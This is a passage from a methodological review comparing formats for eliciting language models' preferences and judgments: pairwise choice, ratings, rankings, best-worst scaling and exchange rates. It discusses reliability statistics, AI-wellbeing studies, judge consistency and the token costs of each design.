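There is also reason to expect ramps and choices to differ even if the model's preferences are stable, because a ramp's score depends on how much worse the outcome gets at each step. Suppose the steps for criticism run from a mild remark to a stream of insults, and the steps for shutdown run from a 1% chance to a 5% chance. A model might give up points at the third step of criticism and never give them up to avoid shutdown. Shutdown would then look more acceptable than criticism, although the model might always choose criticism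 over certain shutdown. In the verbal ramp, the steps for four of the outcomes change a probability, delay, duration or count, while the steps for the other 11 change intensity. When Hung removed those four outcomes from every instrument, the share that depended on the instrument fell from 87.6% to 77.7%. Unequal steps among the other 11 could account for some of the remaining share.

### One model's ordering and differences between models

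Hung also calculates how well the results would carry over to new instruments. The *generalisability coefficient* is the share of variance in the averaged scores that a fresh set of instruments and repeats would reproduce:

coefficient = m / (m + i/n + e/(nr))

Here m is the variance between models that all instruments share, i is the part that changes with the instrument, e is the variation between repeats, n is the number of instruments and r is the number of repeats. With m = 0.0279, i = 0.1963 and e = 0.3279, five instruments and five repeats give a coefficient of 0.348. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. More repeats would help little, since even unlimited repeats would raise the coefficient for five instruments only to 0.42.

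These figures apply to differences between models. Measuring how a single model orders the outcomes is easier, because the ordering that all the models share also counts. Including this shared ordering adds the first row of the variance table to m and the second row to i, and the same formula then gives the following results.

| What the researcher wants to know | One instrument, one repeat | Five instruments, five repeats | Instruments needed for 0.80, with five repeats |
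|---|---|---|---|
| How this model differs from others | 0.05 | 0.35 | 38 |
| How this model orders the outcomes | 0.21 | 0.65 | 11 |

Hung concludes that a study with one instrument reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the preferences it reports. For a study that reports one model's whole ordering, a fifth is a better estimate. That is still poor. It corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.30 between two instruments for the same model, even after removing the variation between repeats.

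The figure of 38 instruments is also a very rough projection. Given the interval around the main result, the number needed could be anywhere from about 15 to several hundred. The projection assumes that new instruments would resemble a random draw from the same population as the first five, which include two pairs of near-duplicates.

Hung then calculated a coefficient for each outcome to show whether the instruments agree about which models like that outcome more than other models do. Only the coefficient for human oversight was above 0.80. The table gives four of the 15 results.

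| Outcome | Variance between models on every instrument | Variance between models that changes with the instrument | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.77 |
| Running as parallel instances | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| Deletion of weights | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.00 |

A coefficient can be low because the models hardly differ in their scores, as with parallel instances, or because they differ a great deal but in a different way on each instrument, as with the deletion of weights. Memory across conversations, cuts in computing power and the ability to leave a distressing conversation also had coefficients of zero. Hung notes that companies already make decisions about some of these outcomes. But with only five models, each coefficient is imprecise, and the order of the 15 could easily change in a larger study.

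### Refusals and other differences between the instruments

The main analysis needs a score in every cell, so Hung excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, leaving five models. Only 63% of Claude's replies were usable, and 18% were refusals. Hermes did worse, and about a third of its replies ran into the length limit. The correlations between instruments do include these three models, so those correlations use averages that are missing some answers.

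Models gave usable replies to 92% of the verbal-ramp questions but only 72% of the exchange-rate questions, where 9% of replies were refusals. Among the usable exchange rates, all of Claude's and 96% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were exactly zero, so they contained little information about either model. Gemini stayed in the main analysis, where a few non-zero answers determined its whole exchange-rate profile. This probably exaggerated the disagreement somewhat, but the disagreement figure was still at least 81% when any one instrument was left out, including the exchange-rate questions.

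An exchange rate does not have to come from a direct question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers what models would pay for a feature from their choices. It fits a logit and divides the feature's effect on choice by the effect of price:

willingness to pay = −(coefficient of the feature) / (coefficient of price)

If the coefficient is 0.6 for a view and −0.02 for each extra dollar, the view is worth $30. Doubling the noise halves both coefficients but leaves the $30 unchanged, so dollar values are convenient for comparing formats. But the estimates varied widely when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Noisier answers would make each estimate less precise but would not change the underlying value.

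Exchange rates also allow a stricter test of consistency than rankings do. If a model would trade one vaccine for two libraries and one library for three free hours, it should trade one vaccine for six free hours. If it would instead trade one vaccine for ten free hours, its exchange rates are inconsistent, even though they all imply the same ranking.

The main limitation of Hung's study for comparing formats is that its instruments differ in much more than format. Each has its own wording and scoring, and the ramps place the outcome inside a game with points. Hung tested only one wording of each instrument, but wording alone seems unlikely to reduce a correlation from 0.99 to 0.01, because in the film study different wordings of the question about a model's own preference agreed about as well as repeat runs did. The points game is a more plausible cause. The study also can't show whether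 ratings, rankings or best-worst answers would agree with pairwise choice, because forced choice is the only one of the five formats it includes in its usual form.

### Pairwise choices and ratings of the same experiences

*AI Wellbeing* comes closer to comparing formats, since it collected both pairwise choices and seven-point ratings of conversation transcripts. Williams reports that the correlation between the fitted utilities and the ratings averaged 0.47 across 42 models. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the two formats would put about 66% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated scores.

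That is moderate agreement, and the underlying agreement is probably higher, because ratings on a seven-point scale contain many ties and both measurements contain noise. How much higher is unclear without the formats' reliabilities. The corrected correlation would be 0.78 if each format had a reliability of 0.60, but only 0.52 if each had a reliability of 0.90.

Both formats asked about happiness, but only the rating prompt asked the model to be fully honest. A pairwise prompt also shows the model two transcripts, so the second may change how the model judges the first. A tedious clerical task might seem neutral by itself but pleasant beside a conversation in which the user threatens the model.

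The two formats agreed more closely in larger models. The researchers interpret this as a sign that larger models have a more coherent kind of wellbeing. But Williams also reports that pairwise choices became more coherent with size. More consistent answers in each format would raise the correlation between the formats even if the underlying agreement stayed the same. Dividing each model's correlation by its own reliability would show whether reduced noise explains the whole increase.

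In another experiment, *AI Wellbeing* tested the connection by optimising texts and images to win forced choices, then checking other measures. These inputs also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness, although ratings had played no part in the optimisation. This is stronger evidence of a common cause than a correlation, because the researchers deliberately changed one measure and the other changed too. The texts are a weak test, however. One, written for Qwen 2.5 72B, lists sunlight, fresh bread and good friends and contains the words "happy" and "content", so it might raise a happiness rating simply by mentioning happiness. That explanation is less plausible for the images, which look like noise to people, though the models described some as kittens and smiling faces.

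### Finding zero

A correlation doesn't depend on where zero lies, so the two formats could order all the experiences the same way and still differ on which are bad. *AI Wellbeing* places a zero point on its utility scale, with writing good news at +1.09, help with code at +0.70, tedious tasks at −0.33 and attempts to break the model's safety rules at −1.63.

Pairwise choices can provide a zero point if some of the options are bundles. An experience is good if adding it to another one makes the result better. Suppose the fitted utilities are 5 for writing a poem, 4 for fixing some code and 6 for doing both, with zero in an arbitrary place. If the true values add up, and the true zero is at z on this scale, then

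(6 − z) = (5 − z) + (4 − z)

so z is 3. The poem is then worth 2, the code 1 and both together 3. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that values add up. If a second pleasant task adds less than it would by itself, and the bundle gets only 5.5, the zero moves to 3.5 and the code appears to be worth half as much. According to Williams, the models' comparisons of bundles in *AI Wellbeing* did suggest that the sizes of the utilities were meaningful as well as their order.

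Ratings have their own zero point, the neutral grade 4, and comparing it with the zero point of the utility scale would be a useful test of agreement. In the study's results, handling nonsensical input has a utility of −0.04, so models should rate it close to 4. If they rated it 6, the formats would disagree about whether the experience was good, even if ratings and utilities were highly correlated.

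### What agreement between formats can establish

Williams accepts that the answers in *AI Wellbeing* are coherent but doubts that they measure pleasant and unpleasant states. The study also gave models a function for ending a conversation, and models used it more often in conversations with low utility, though some did so much more reliably than others. For example, Williams suggests that a model may have learned which requests are inappropriate. That judgement could make it end such conversations and also report that they made it sad, without any unpleasant state behind either behaviour.

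The same argument applies to choices and ratings. A model could judge how appropriate each conversation was and use that judgement in both formats, and the two orderings would agree. Agreement between formats therefore shows that they share a source, but not what the source is. That is enough for a researcher who only needs a stable "as if" ordering, but the identity of the source matters more for claims about welfare.

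Internal measurements could narrow the possibilities. In *AI Wellbeing*, a simple linear probe read utilities from the models' internal activity and predicted 82.9% of choices, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted to the choices themselves. Williams notes that the researchers did not test whether changing this activity would change the choices. He cites a later experiment by Gilg and colleagues in which pushing the activity along one direction changed which task Gemma 3 27B chose, though the method did not work on the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. Applying the same push while the model rates tasks one at a time would test whether choices and ratings depend on the same internal quantity, which a correlation cannot do.

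### Statements and behaviour

Tagliabue and Dung compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times in each of three wordings, and identified the most frequent themes. Then they placed each model in an environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's most frequent themes. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

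In the first condition, the models explored freely. In the second, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost two. In the third, the favourite room paid two coins and the criticism room paid 20. The table shows the share of letters each model read in its favourite room, averaged over ten sessions. An even split would be 25%.

| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs the most | Criticism room pays the most |
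|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | About 20% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favored the themes they had named. Sonnet 3.7 did not, but this doesn't necessarily contradict its stated interests, since a model with weak preferences should show them weakly in both measurements. Its stated interests were also less definite. When asked what it would discuss with complete freedom, it mentioned its three leading themes 44, 40 and 39 times, while Sonnet 4 mentioned consciousness 79 times and its third theme 42 times.

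The coins make the other two columns hard to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that reading a quarter of the letters in a room that costs ten times as much still indicates a strong preference. But the models had no use for the coins, and the fee applied to entering the room, so a model could pay once and read every letter. In the third condition, Sonnet 3.7 earned an average of 1,150 coins per session, largely by walking in and out of the criticism room. It was pursuing coins, so its visits to that room are weak evidence of whether it liked criticism.

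The experiment also doesn't compare full orderings. The models never stated how much they liked coding, repetitive tasks or criticism, so the comparison covers only the favourite. Researchers could make a closer comparison by asking the models to rank the four rooms first, then counting the letters.

Their second experiment shows how easily ratings can change even when the format stays the same. Four models rated 42 statements about their own wellbeing from 1 to 7, giving a possible total of 42 to 294, in a version of a questionnaire designed for people. The researchers then added irrelevant instructions, such as putting the reply in a code block. For Opus 4, the code block raised the average total from 178 to 204, or about 0.6 points per statement. Repeated runs within each condition had a standard deviation of less than five points. Half of the statements have reversed scoring, so a habit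 of giving higher numbers can't explain the increase.

A researcher who compared pairwise choices with only one of these versions might blame the format for a difference that the code block caused. However, the totals do not show whether the order of the 42 statements by reported wellbeing changed. If every statement moved by the same amount toward greater wellbeing, the order would stay the same.

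### Scores and comparisons in a judging task

Evidence on judging covers more models and many more items. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 650 questions, each with six answers and therefore 15 pairs. For the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. For the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers were much closer in quality.

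Each judge scored every answer twice and also compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The two formats agreed if the answer with the higher average score also won the comparison. The table shows the results for five of the judges and how often their pairwise verdicts on the hard set changed when the answers swapped places.

| Judge | Formats agree, easy set | Formats agree, hard set | Verdict changes with order, hard set |
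|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 78% | 42% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 40% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 20% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46% | 38% | 46% |

These were the highest and lowest rates of agreement on both sets, with two other judges for comparison. Two unrelated orderings without ties would agree on half of the pairs, so a rate of 20% suggests that many ties counted as disagreements, not that the formats usually gave opposite orders. For example, if 60% of pairs had equal scores and all of these counted against the judge, a 20% agreement rate would mean that the formats agreed on half of the remaining pairs. The rates therefore count ties, which lose information, the same way as reversals, which would put the outcomes in a different order.

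Feng and colleagues think the problem lies mainly in direct scores, because a model that sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with and relies on a poorly calibrated scale. Similarly, Licht and colleagues cite a study in which human annotators' pairwise comparisons measured social science concepts more reliably than experts' direct ratings. But they also found that language models' ratings can order texts about as well as pairwise comparisons do when the grades are weighted by probability. This weighting breaks most ties, so it might remove some of the disagreement that Feng and colleagues found.

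The pairwise verdicts were also unreliable, as the last column shows, but a judge's consistency in pairwise choice is a poor guide to whether its ratings will give the same ordering as its comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 judges when the order of the options changed, yet its scores and comparisons agreed less often on the hard set than those of Llama 3.1 8B, the least consistent.

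Feng and colleagues also suggest that models change their criteria depending on which answers they see. When a model wrote down its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair, its sensitivity to order fell by 16%, and conflicts with a single overall ordering fell by 11%. Fixed criteria might also make scores and comparisons agree more often. In a preference task, though, asking a model to write down its values before choosing could create the consistency the researcher wants to measure, since the model might follow its list because the list was in the prompt.

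### The missing comparisons

Five formats make ten possible pairs. The table sorts the available results by pair of formats, and keeps preference tasks apart from judging tasks.

| Formats | Preference tasks | Judging tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and rating | *AI Wellbeing*: average correlation of 0.47 | Feng and colleagues: 20% to 78% agreement |
| Pair and multi-option choice | Buchanan and Foster: an extra option changes the odds | Rajput and colleagues: an extra option changes the odds |
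| Pair and ranking | None | Karnysheva and colleagues: each compared with a specified user's preferences |
| Multi-option choice and ranking | None | Zhao and colleagues: accuracy of the first choice differs |
| Rating and best-worst | None | Human annotators only: correlation of 0.93 |
| Multi-option choice and rating | None | None |
| Ranking and rating | None | None |
| Pair and best-worst | None | None |
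| Multi-option choice and best-worst | None | None |
| Ranking and best-worst | None | None |

On preference tasks, these studies compare only two of the ten pairs of formats, and neither pair includes ranking or best-worst scaling. The result in the second row is only a partial answer, because the odds can change without changing the order.

Five of the missing comparisons would be fairly easy to make with the same wording. "Which would you prefer?" works for two or more outcomes, and small changes turn it into a request for a ranking or for the most and least preferred outcomes. A researcher could use identical descriptions of the vaccine, the library, the free hour and the lost painting in all four formats. Ratings are harder to match because "prefer" implies a comparison. A rating prompt could ask how much the model wants the library to open, but this would change the verb as well as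 the format. To separate the two effects, the researcher could also ask the pairwise question "Which do you want more?"

The permitted answers also have to match. In *Mind the Gap*, the correlation between two pairwise measurements depended heavily on whether the model could answer neutrally. If a rating scale has a neutral grade and the pairwise question forces a choice, the two orderings may differ for that reason alone.

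## What does each format cost?

A researcher who has already compared every pair of outcomes could add ratings, best-worst questions and full rankings for about 3% more calls. The table shows the arithmetic for 100 outcomes of 20 tokens each, with a 40-token instruction in every prompt.

| Design | Calls | Input tokens per call | Total input tokens | Appearances per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
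| All 4,950 pairs, both orders, five samples | 49,500 | 80 | 3,960,000 | 990 |
| 200 best-worst sets of four, five samples | 1,000 | 120 | 120,000 | 40 |
| Five ratings per outcome | 500 | 60 | 30,000 | 5 |
| Ten full rankings, shuffled each time | 10 | 2,040 | 20,400 | 10 |

Multi-option choice from the same 200 sets would cost as much as best-worst scaling but yield one letter per answer instead of two.

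The pairwise total is so large because the design shows each outcome 990 times. Each appearance in a pair uses only 40 input tokens, compared with 60 in a rating, where every outcome needs its own copy of the instruction. A set of four uses 30 tokens per appearance, and the full ranking about 20. These differences become proportionally small when the model judges long texts. With texts of 500 tokens, a rating would use 540 tokens per appearance and a pair 520.

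The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of outcomes. With 500 outcomes, the same pairwise design would take about 1.25 million calls, while rating each outcome five times would take 2,500.

Ten calls for the rankings is optimistic, since a model may not order 100 outcomes reliably, and one invalid reply would lose a tenth of the data. Splitting each ranking into ten lists of ten takes 100 calls but increases the input to only 24,000 tokens. The outcomes would need to be regrouped at random in each round so that those in different lists could be compared.

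### Output and reasoning

A one-letter answer adds very little to these figures, a printed ranking of 100 labels adds perhaps 200 to 300 tokens, and reasoning can add far more. *SEAL* (2026), a study of methods for judging model answers, estimates costs at $2 per million input tokens and $17 per million output tokens, and counts billed reasoning as output. At those prices, any reply longer than nine tokens costs more than an 80-token pair prompt. When *SEAL* rated answers to programming problems one at a time, output made up a tenth of the tokens but about half of the cost.

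Suppose the model reasons for 300 tokens before each answer. At the same prices, the full pairwise design costs about $8 for input and $252 for reasoning. Best-worst scaling costs $0.24 for input and $5.10 for reasoning, and ratings cost $0.06 and $2.55. A ranking of 100 outcomes would probably need longer reasoning, but even at 5,000 tokens each, the reasoning for all ten rankings would cost only $0.85.

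Reasoning also makes the number of calls a poor way to compare costs between models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well models judge machine learning research, Gemini and GPT models set to "low" effort produced roughly ten times as many tokens per judgment as Claude Opus 4.7 at the same setting. Reasoning can't always be turned off. Hung left it on for all eight models because Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an error without it, and Hermes hit its length limit in four of seven test calls.

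### How much one answer can tell

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much information an answer can provide. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The limit in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers.

| Question | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Maximum bits per 1,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
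| Pair | 2 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Favourite of four | 4 | 2 | 16.7 |
| Ten-point rating | 10 | 3.32 | 55.4 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.58 | 29.9 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 | 38.2 |

A ranking of four settles six pairs but carries less than six bits, because some of the pairwise results follow from the others.

A complete order of 100 outcomes contains about 525 bits. Finding it therefore takes at least 525 pairwise answers or 147 best-worst answers, even if the model never makes an error. One round of ten-point ratings carries at most 332 bits, which is too few for a complete order, so some outcomes must tie.

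Real answers fall well short of these limits. If the researcher starts with no idea which of two outcomes a model prefers, and the model picks its preferred one 80% of the time, one answer provides only 0.28 bits about the preference. Position bias also reduces the information. If a model picks the first option regardless of content in half of the trials, and its favorite in the other half, an answer provides 0.31 bits. Counterbalancing stops this bias from favoring either outcome, but it does not recover the lost information. Ratings lose information when they cluster on a few grades. A model that uses only three of the ten grades, equally often, can provide at most 1.58 bits per rating.

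Repeating a question adds almost no information unless the answers vary. In the film study, repeated answers nearly always matched, so asking each question five times would have taken five times as many calls and added little. If a model always repeats itself, the 49,500 calls in the full pairwise design contain no more information than the first 9,900. Spreading the same calls over different wordings would be more useful, and in Hung's projections, adding whole instruments helps more than adding repeats.

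If the developer provides answer probabilities and the model answers without reasoning, one call per order can replace the five samples, which reduces the full pairwise design to 9,900 calls.

### Asking fewer pairs

A researcher who only wants to put the outcomes in order can skip most of the 4,950 pairs. A good sorting method needs roughly n × log₂(n) comparisons for n items, which is 664 for 100 outcomes. Presenting each of those pairs in both orders, with five samples per order, takes 6,640 calls and about 531,000 input tokens, 87% less than the full design. Each outcome appears in about 13 pairs instead of 99.

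The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Mazeika and colleagues report that choosing pairs adaptively was more accurate than choosing them at random for the same number of queries. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated a judge that compares 1,000 texts for biased language, and found that matching texts with similar scores consistently gave a better ranking than matching them at random. Dropping the highest- and lowest-scoring texts from later rounds cut the number of comparisons from 12,000 to the equivalent of 4,759, while the correlation with the true order fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. One disadvantage of adaptive methods is that each batch has to wait for the results of the one before.

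A researcher who only needs the model's favourite could run a knockout tournament, as *SEAL* does with model answers. With 100 outcomes, this takes 99 pairs, or 990 calls if each pair is sampled five times in each order. But one wrong result can eliminate the true favourite, and the researcher learns little about the order of the rest.

A sparse design is also poor at detecting inconsistency, because tests for cycles and strong transitivity need groups of three outcomes in which every pair is compared. One hundred outcomes form 161,700 groups of three, but if the researcher draws 664 pairs at random, only about 390 groups will have all three pairs. Chawla and colleagues had only 50 items per task, so they could ask about every pair.

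Adding a 101st outcome to the full pairwise design later requires 100 new pairs, or 1,000 calls, while rating it five times requires only five calls. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) describes a compromise for judging tasks, which is to compare each new item with a fixed number of items that already have scores. With 13 such comparisons, the new outcome would take 130 calls. The paper presents the choice between this method and direct rating as a trade-off between cost and protection from the biases of ratings.

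### Equal calls, equal tokens and equal precision

A fair comparison of formats depends on what the researcher holds equal, such as the number of calls or input tokens. With 1,000 calls, the researcher can collect ten ratings per outcome, five answers to each of 200 best-worst sets, or ten answers to each of 100 pairs. The best-worst calls use twice as many input tokens as the ratings. With 120,000 input tokens instead, the researcher can collect 2,000 ratings, 1,500 pairwise answers, 1,000 best-worst answers, or 58 full rankings.

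Neither budget shows what it costs to measure the preferences equally well. For that, the researcher needs to know the reliability of one round of each format. If r is that reliability and R is the target, the number of rounds needed is

rounds = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Suppose one round of ratings takes 100 calls and has a reliability of 0.50, while one round of 200 best-worst sets has a reliability of 0.70. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ratings need four rounds to reach 0.80, and best-worst scaling needs 1.7, which rounds up to two. Both formats therefore take 400 calls, but best-worst scaling uses 48,000 input tokens and ratings use 24,000. The formula assumes that each round makes new, independent errors, so it does not apply to a model that repeats its answers. More rounds also will not remove a bias that all of them share.

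*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini choose the best of four answers to a prompt, either by scoring each answer or by comparing all six pairs. Scoring achieved 26% of the gain that perfect selection would have given over random choice. Comparing all the pairs achieved 12% and used 2.4 times as many tokens. The study also tested four comparisons per prompt, which achieved 15%. It calls this version "token-matched", but the totals imply that a comparison used about 60% more tokens than a score, so only the number of calls was matched. The same number of tokens would have allowed only two or three comparisons. Scoring did better here whether cost is measured in calls or tokens, but the study found that forced comparisons brought large gains when there were only two answers to choose from.

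Other judging studies disagree about which format is more accurate. In *Tampered ML*, every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored research proposals separately than when it compared them in pairs. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias in pairs. But Licht and colleagues conclude that probability-weighted ratings tend to work better than pairs and also cost less. Whether a cheaper format saves money therefore depends on the model and the task.

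### Reported costs in judging tasks

The clearest cost figures come from engineering. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model ordered 15 antenna designs by how well they met a set of requirements.

| | One list | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 105 |
| Cost | $0.02 | $0.47 |
| Time | 98 seconds | 2,545 seconds |
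| Rank correlation with the reference order | 0.864 | 0.854 |

The list took one call instead of 105, but it cost about 1/24 as much as the full set of pairs because a single list cost over four times as much as a single pair. The difference in correlation is too small to show that either format is better. When Li and colleagues shuffled the list five times, the correlation averaged 0.851 with a standard deviation of 0.011. Five lists would cost about $0.10. The 105 calls cover each pair once, so presenting every pair in both orders would roughly double the pairwise cost.

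The result is encouraging for short lists, but the task was unusually suited to them. The prompt gave the designs' physical measurements in a table and included an example ranked by a human expert. A preference prompt has no equivalent of either.

Haak and Schaer found a similar saving with many more items. In their simulation, three rounds of ten-item lists ordered 1,000 texts with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.92 for 24 rounds of pairs. They counted each list as five calls because of its longer input, so the lists took the equivalent of 1,500 calls and the pairs took 12,000. The 300 lists imply 13,500 pairwise results, slightly more than the 12,000 from direct comparison. Across all the designs they simulated, comparisons inferred from lists were less useful than the same number of direct ones, but lists needed so many fewer calls that they were still more efficient.

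A simulation cannot show whether a real model judges ten texts at once as accurately as two. Haak and Schaer therefore also had GPT-5 nano identify the biased sentences among 3,673 from the news. Its accuracy was 78.4% with lists, which took about 1,100 calls, and 79.6% with pairs, which took about 44,000. Sorting sentences into biased and unbiased is easier than ranking them, so the small difference may understate how much less accurate lists are for ranking.

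Ratings can be cheaper still. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) scored films, wines and moral dilemmas on qualities such as humour or privacy. One version of their method uses a single rating from 0 to 5 for each option on each quality, and the other uses about 30 pairwise judgments. Scoring 100 films on ten qualities therefore takes 1,000 calls with ratings or about 30,000 with pairs. The difference in tokens is probably larger, because the model is told to write two to four sentences of reasoning for each pair but only one short sentence for each rating. The researchers used pairs for their main results because pairs consistently gave better scores, while direct ratings were more likely to drift from one option to the next. They also swapped the order of every pair and kept only the judgments that stayed the same, so some calls produced no data.

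### Costs on preference tasks

No published study appears to compare the cost of these formats when models state their own preferences, but some report how many calls a single format took. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) measured pairwise preferences using 100 "ladders", each a series of related statements that vary step by step. Each ladder needed 210 comparisons with 20 trials each, or about 420,000 calls per model across all ladders. At the prices in *SEAL*, 80 input tokens per call would cost about $67 in total, and 300 tokens of reasoning per call would add about $2,100.

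Hung's study was much smaller, and its 11,528 calls to eight models took 102 minutes. For each model and repeat, forced choice took 60 calls, self-prediction 30, the numeric ramp 75, and the verbal ramp and exchange rate 60 each. Self-prediction gave almost the same average ordering as forced choice with half as many calls, which suggests that a small number of pairs was enough for an average over eight models and five repeats, though it might not be enough for one model.

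Unusable replies also raise the cost of a format. Hung's exchange-rate questions needed about 1.4 calls per usable answer, compared with 1.1 for the verbal ramp. Some answers that counted as usable were still worthless, such as the constant zeros from Claude Opus 4.8. Hung completed one full repeat of every question before starting the next, so that running out of money would have reduced the number of repeats instead of leaving scattered gaps.
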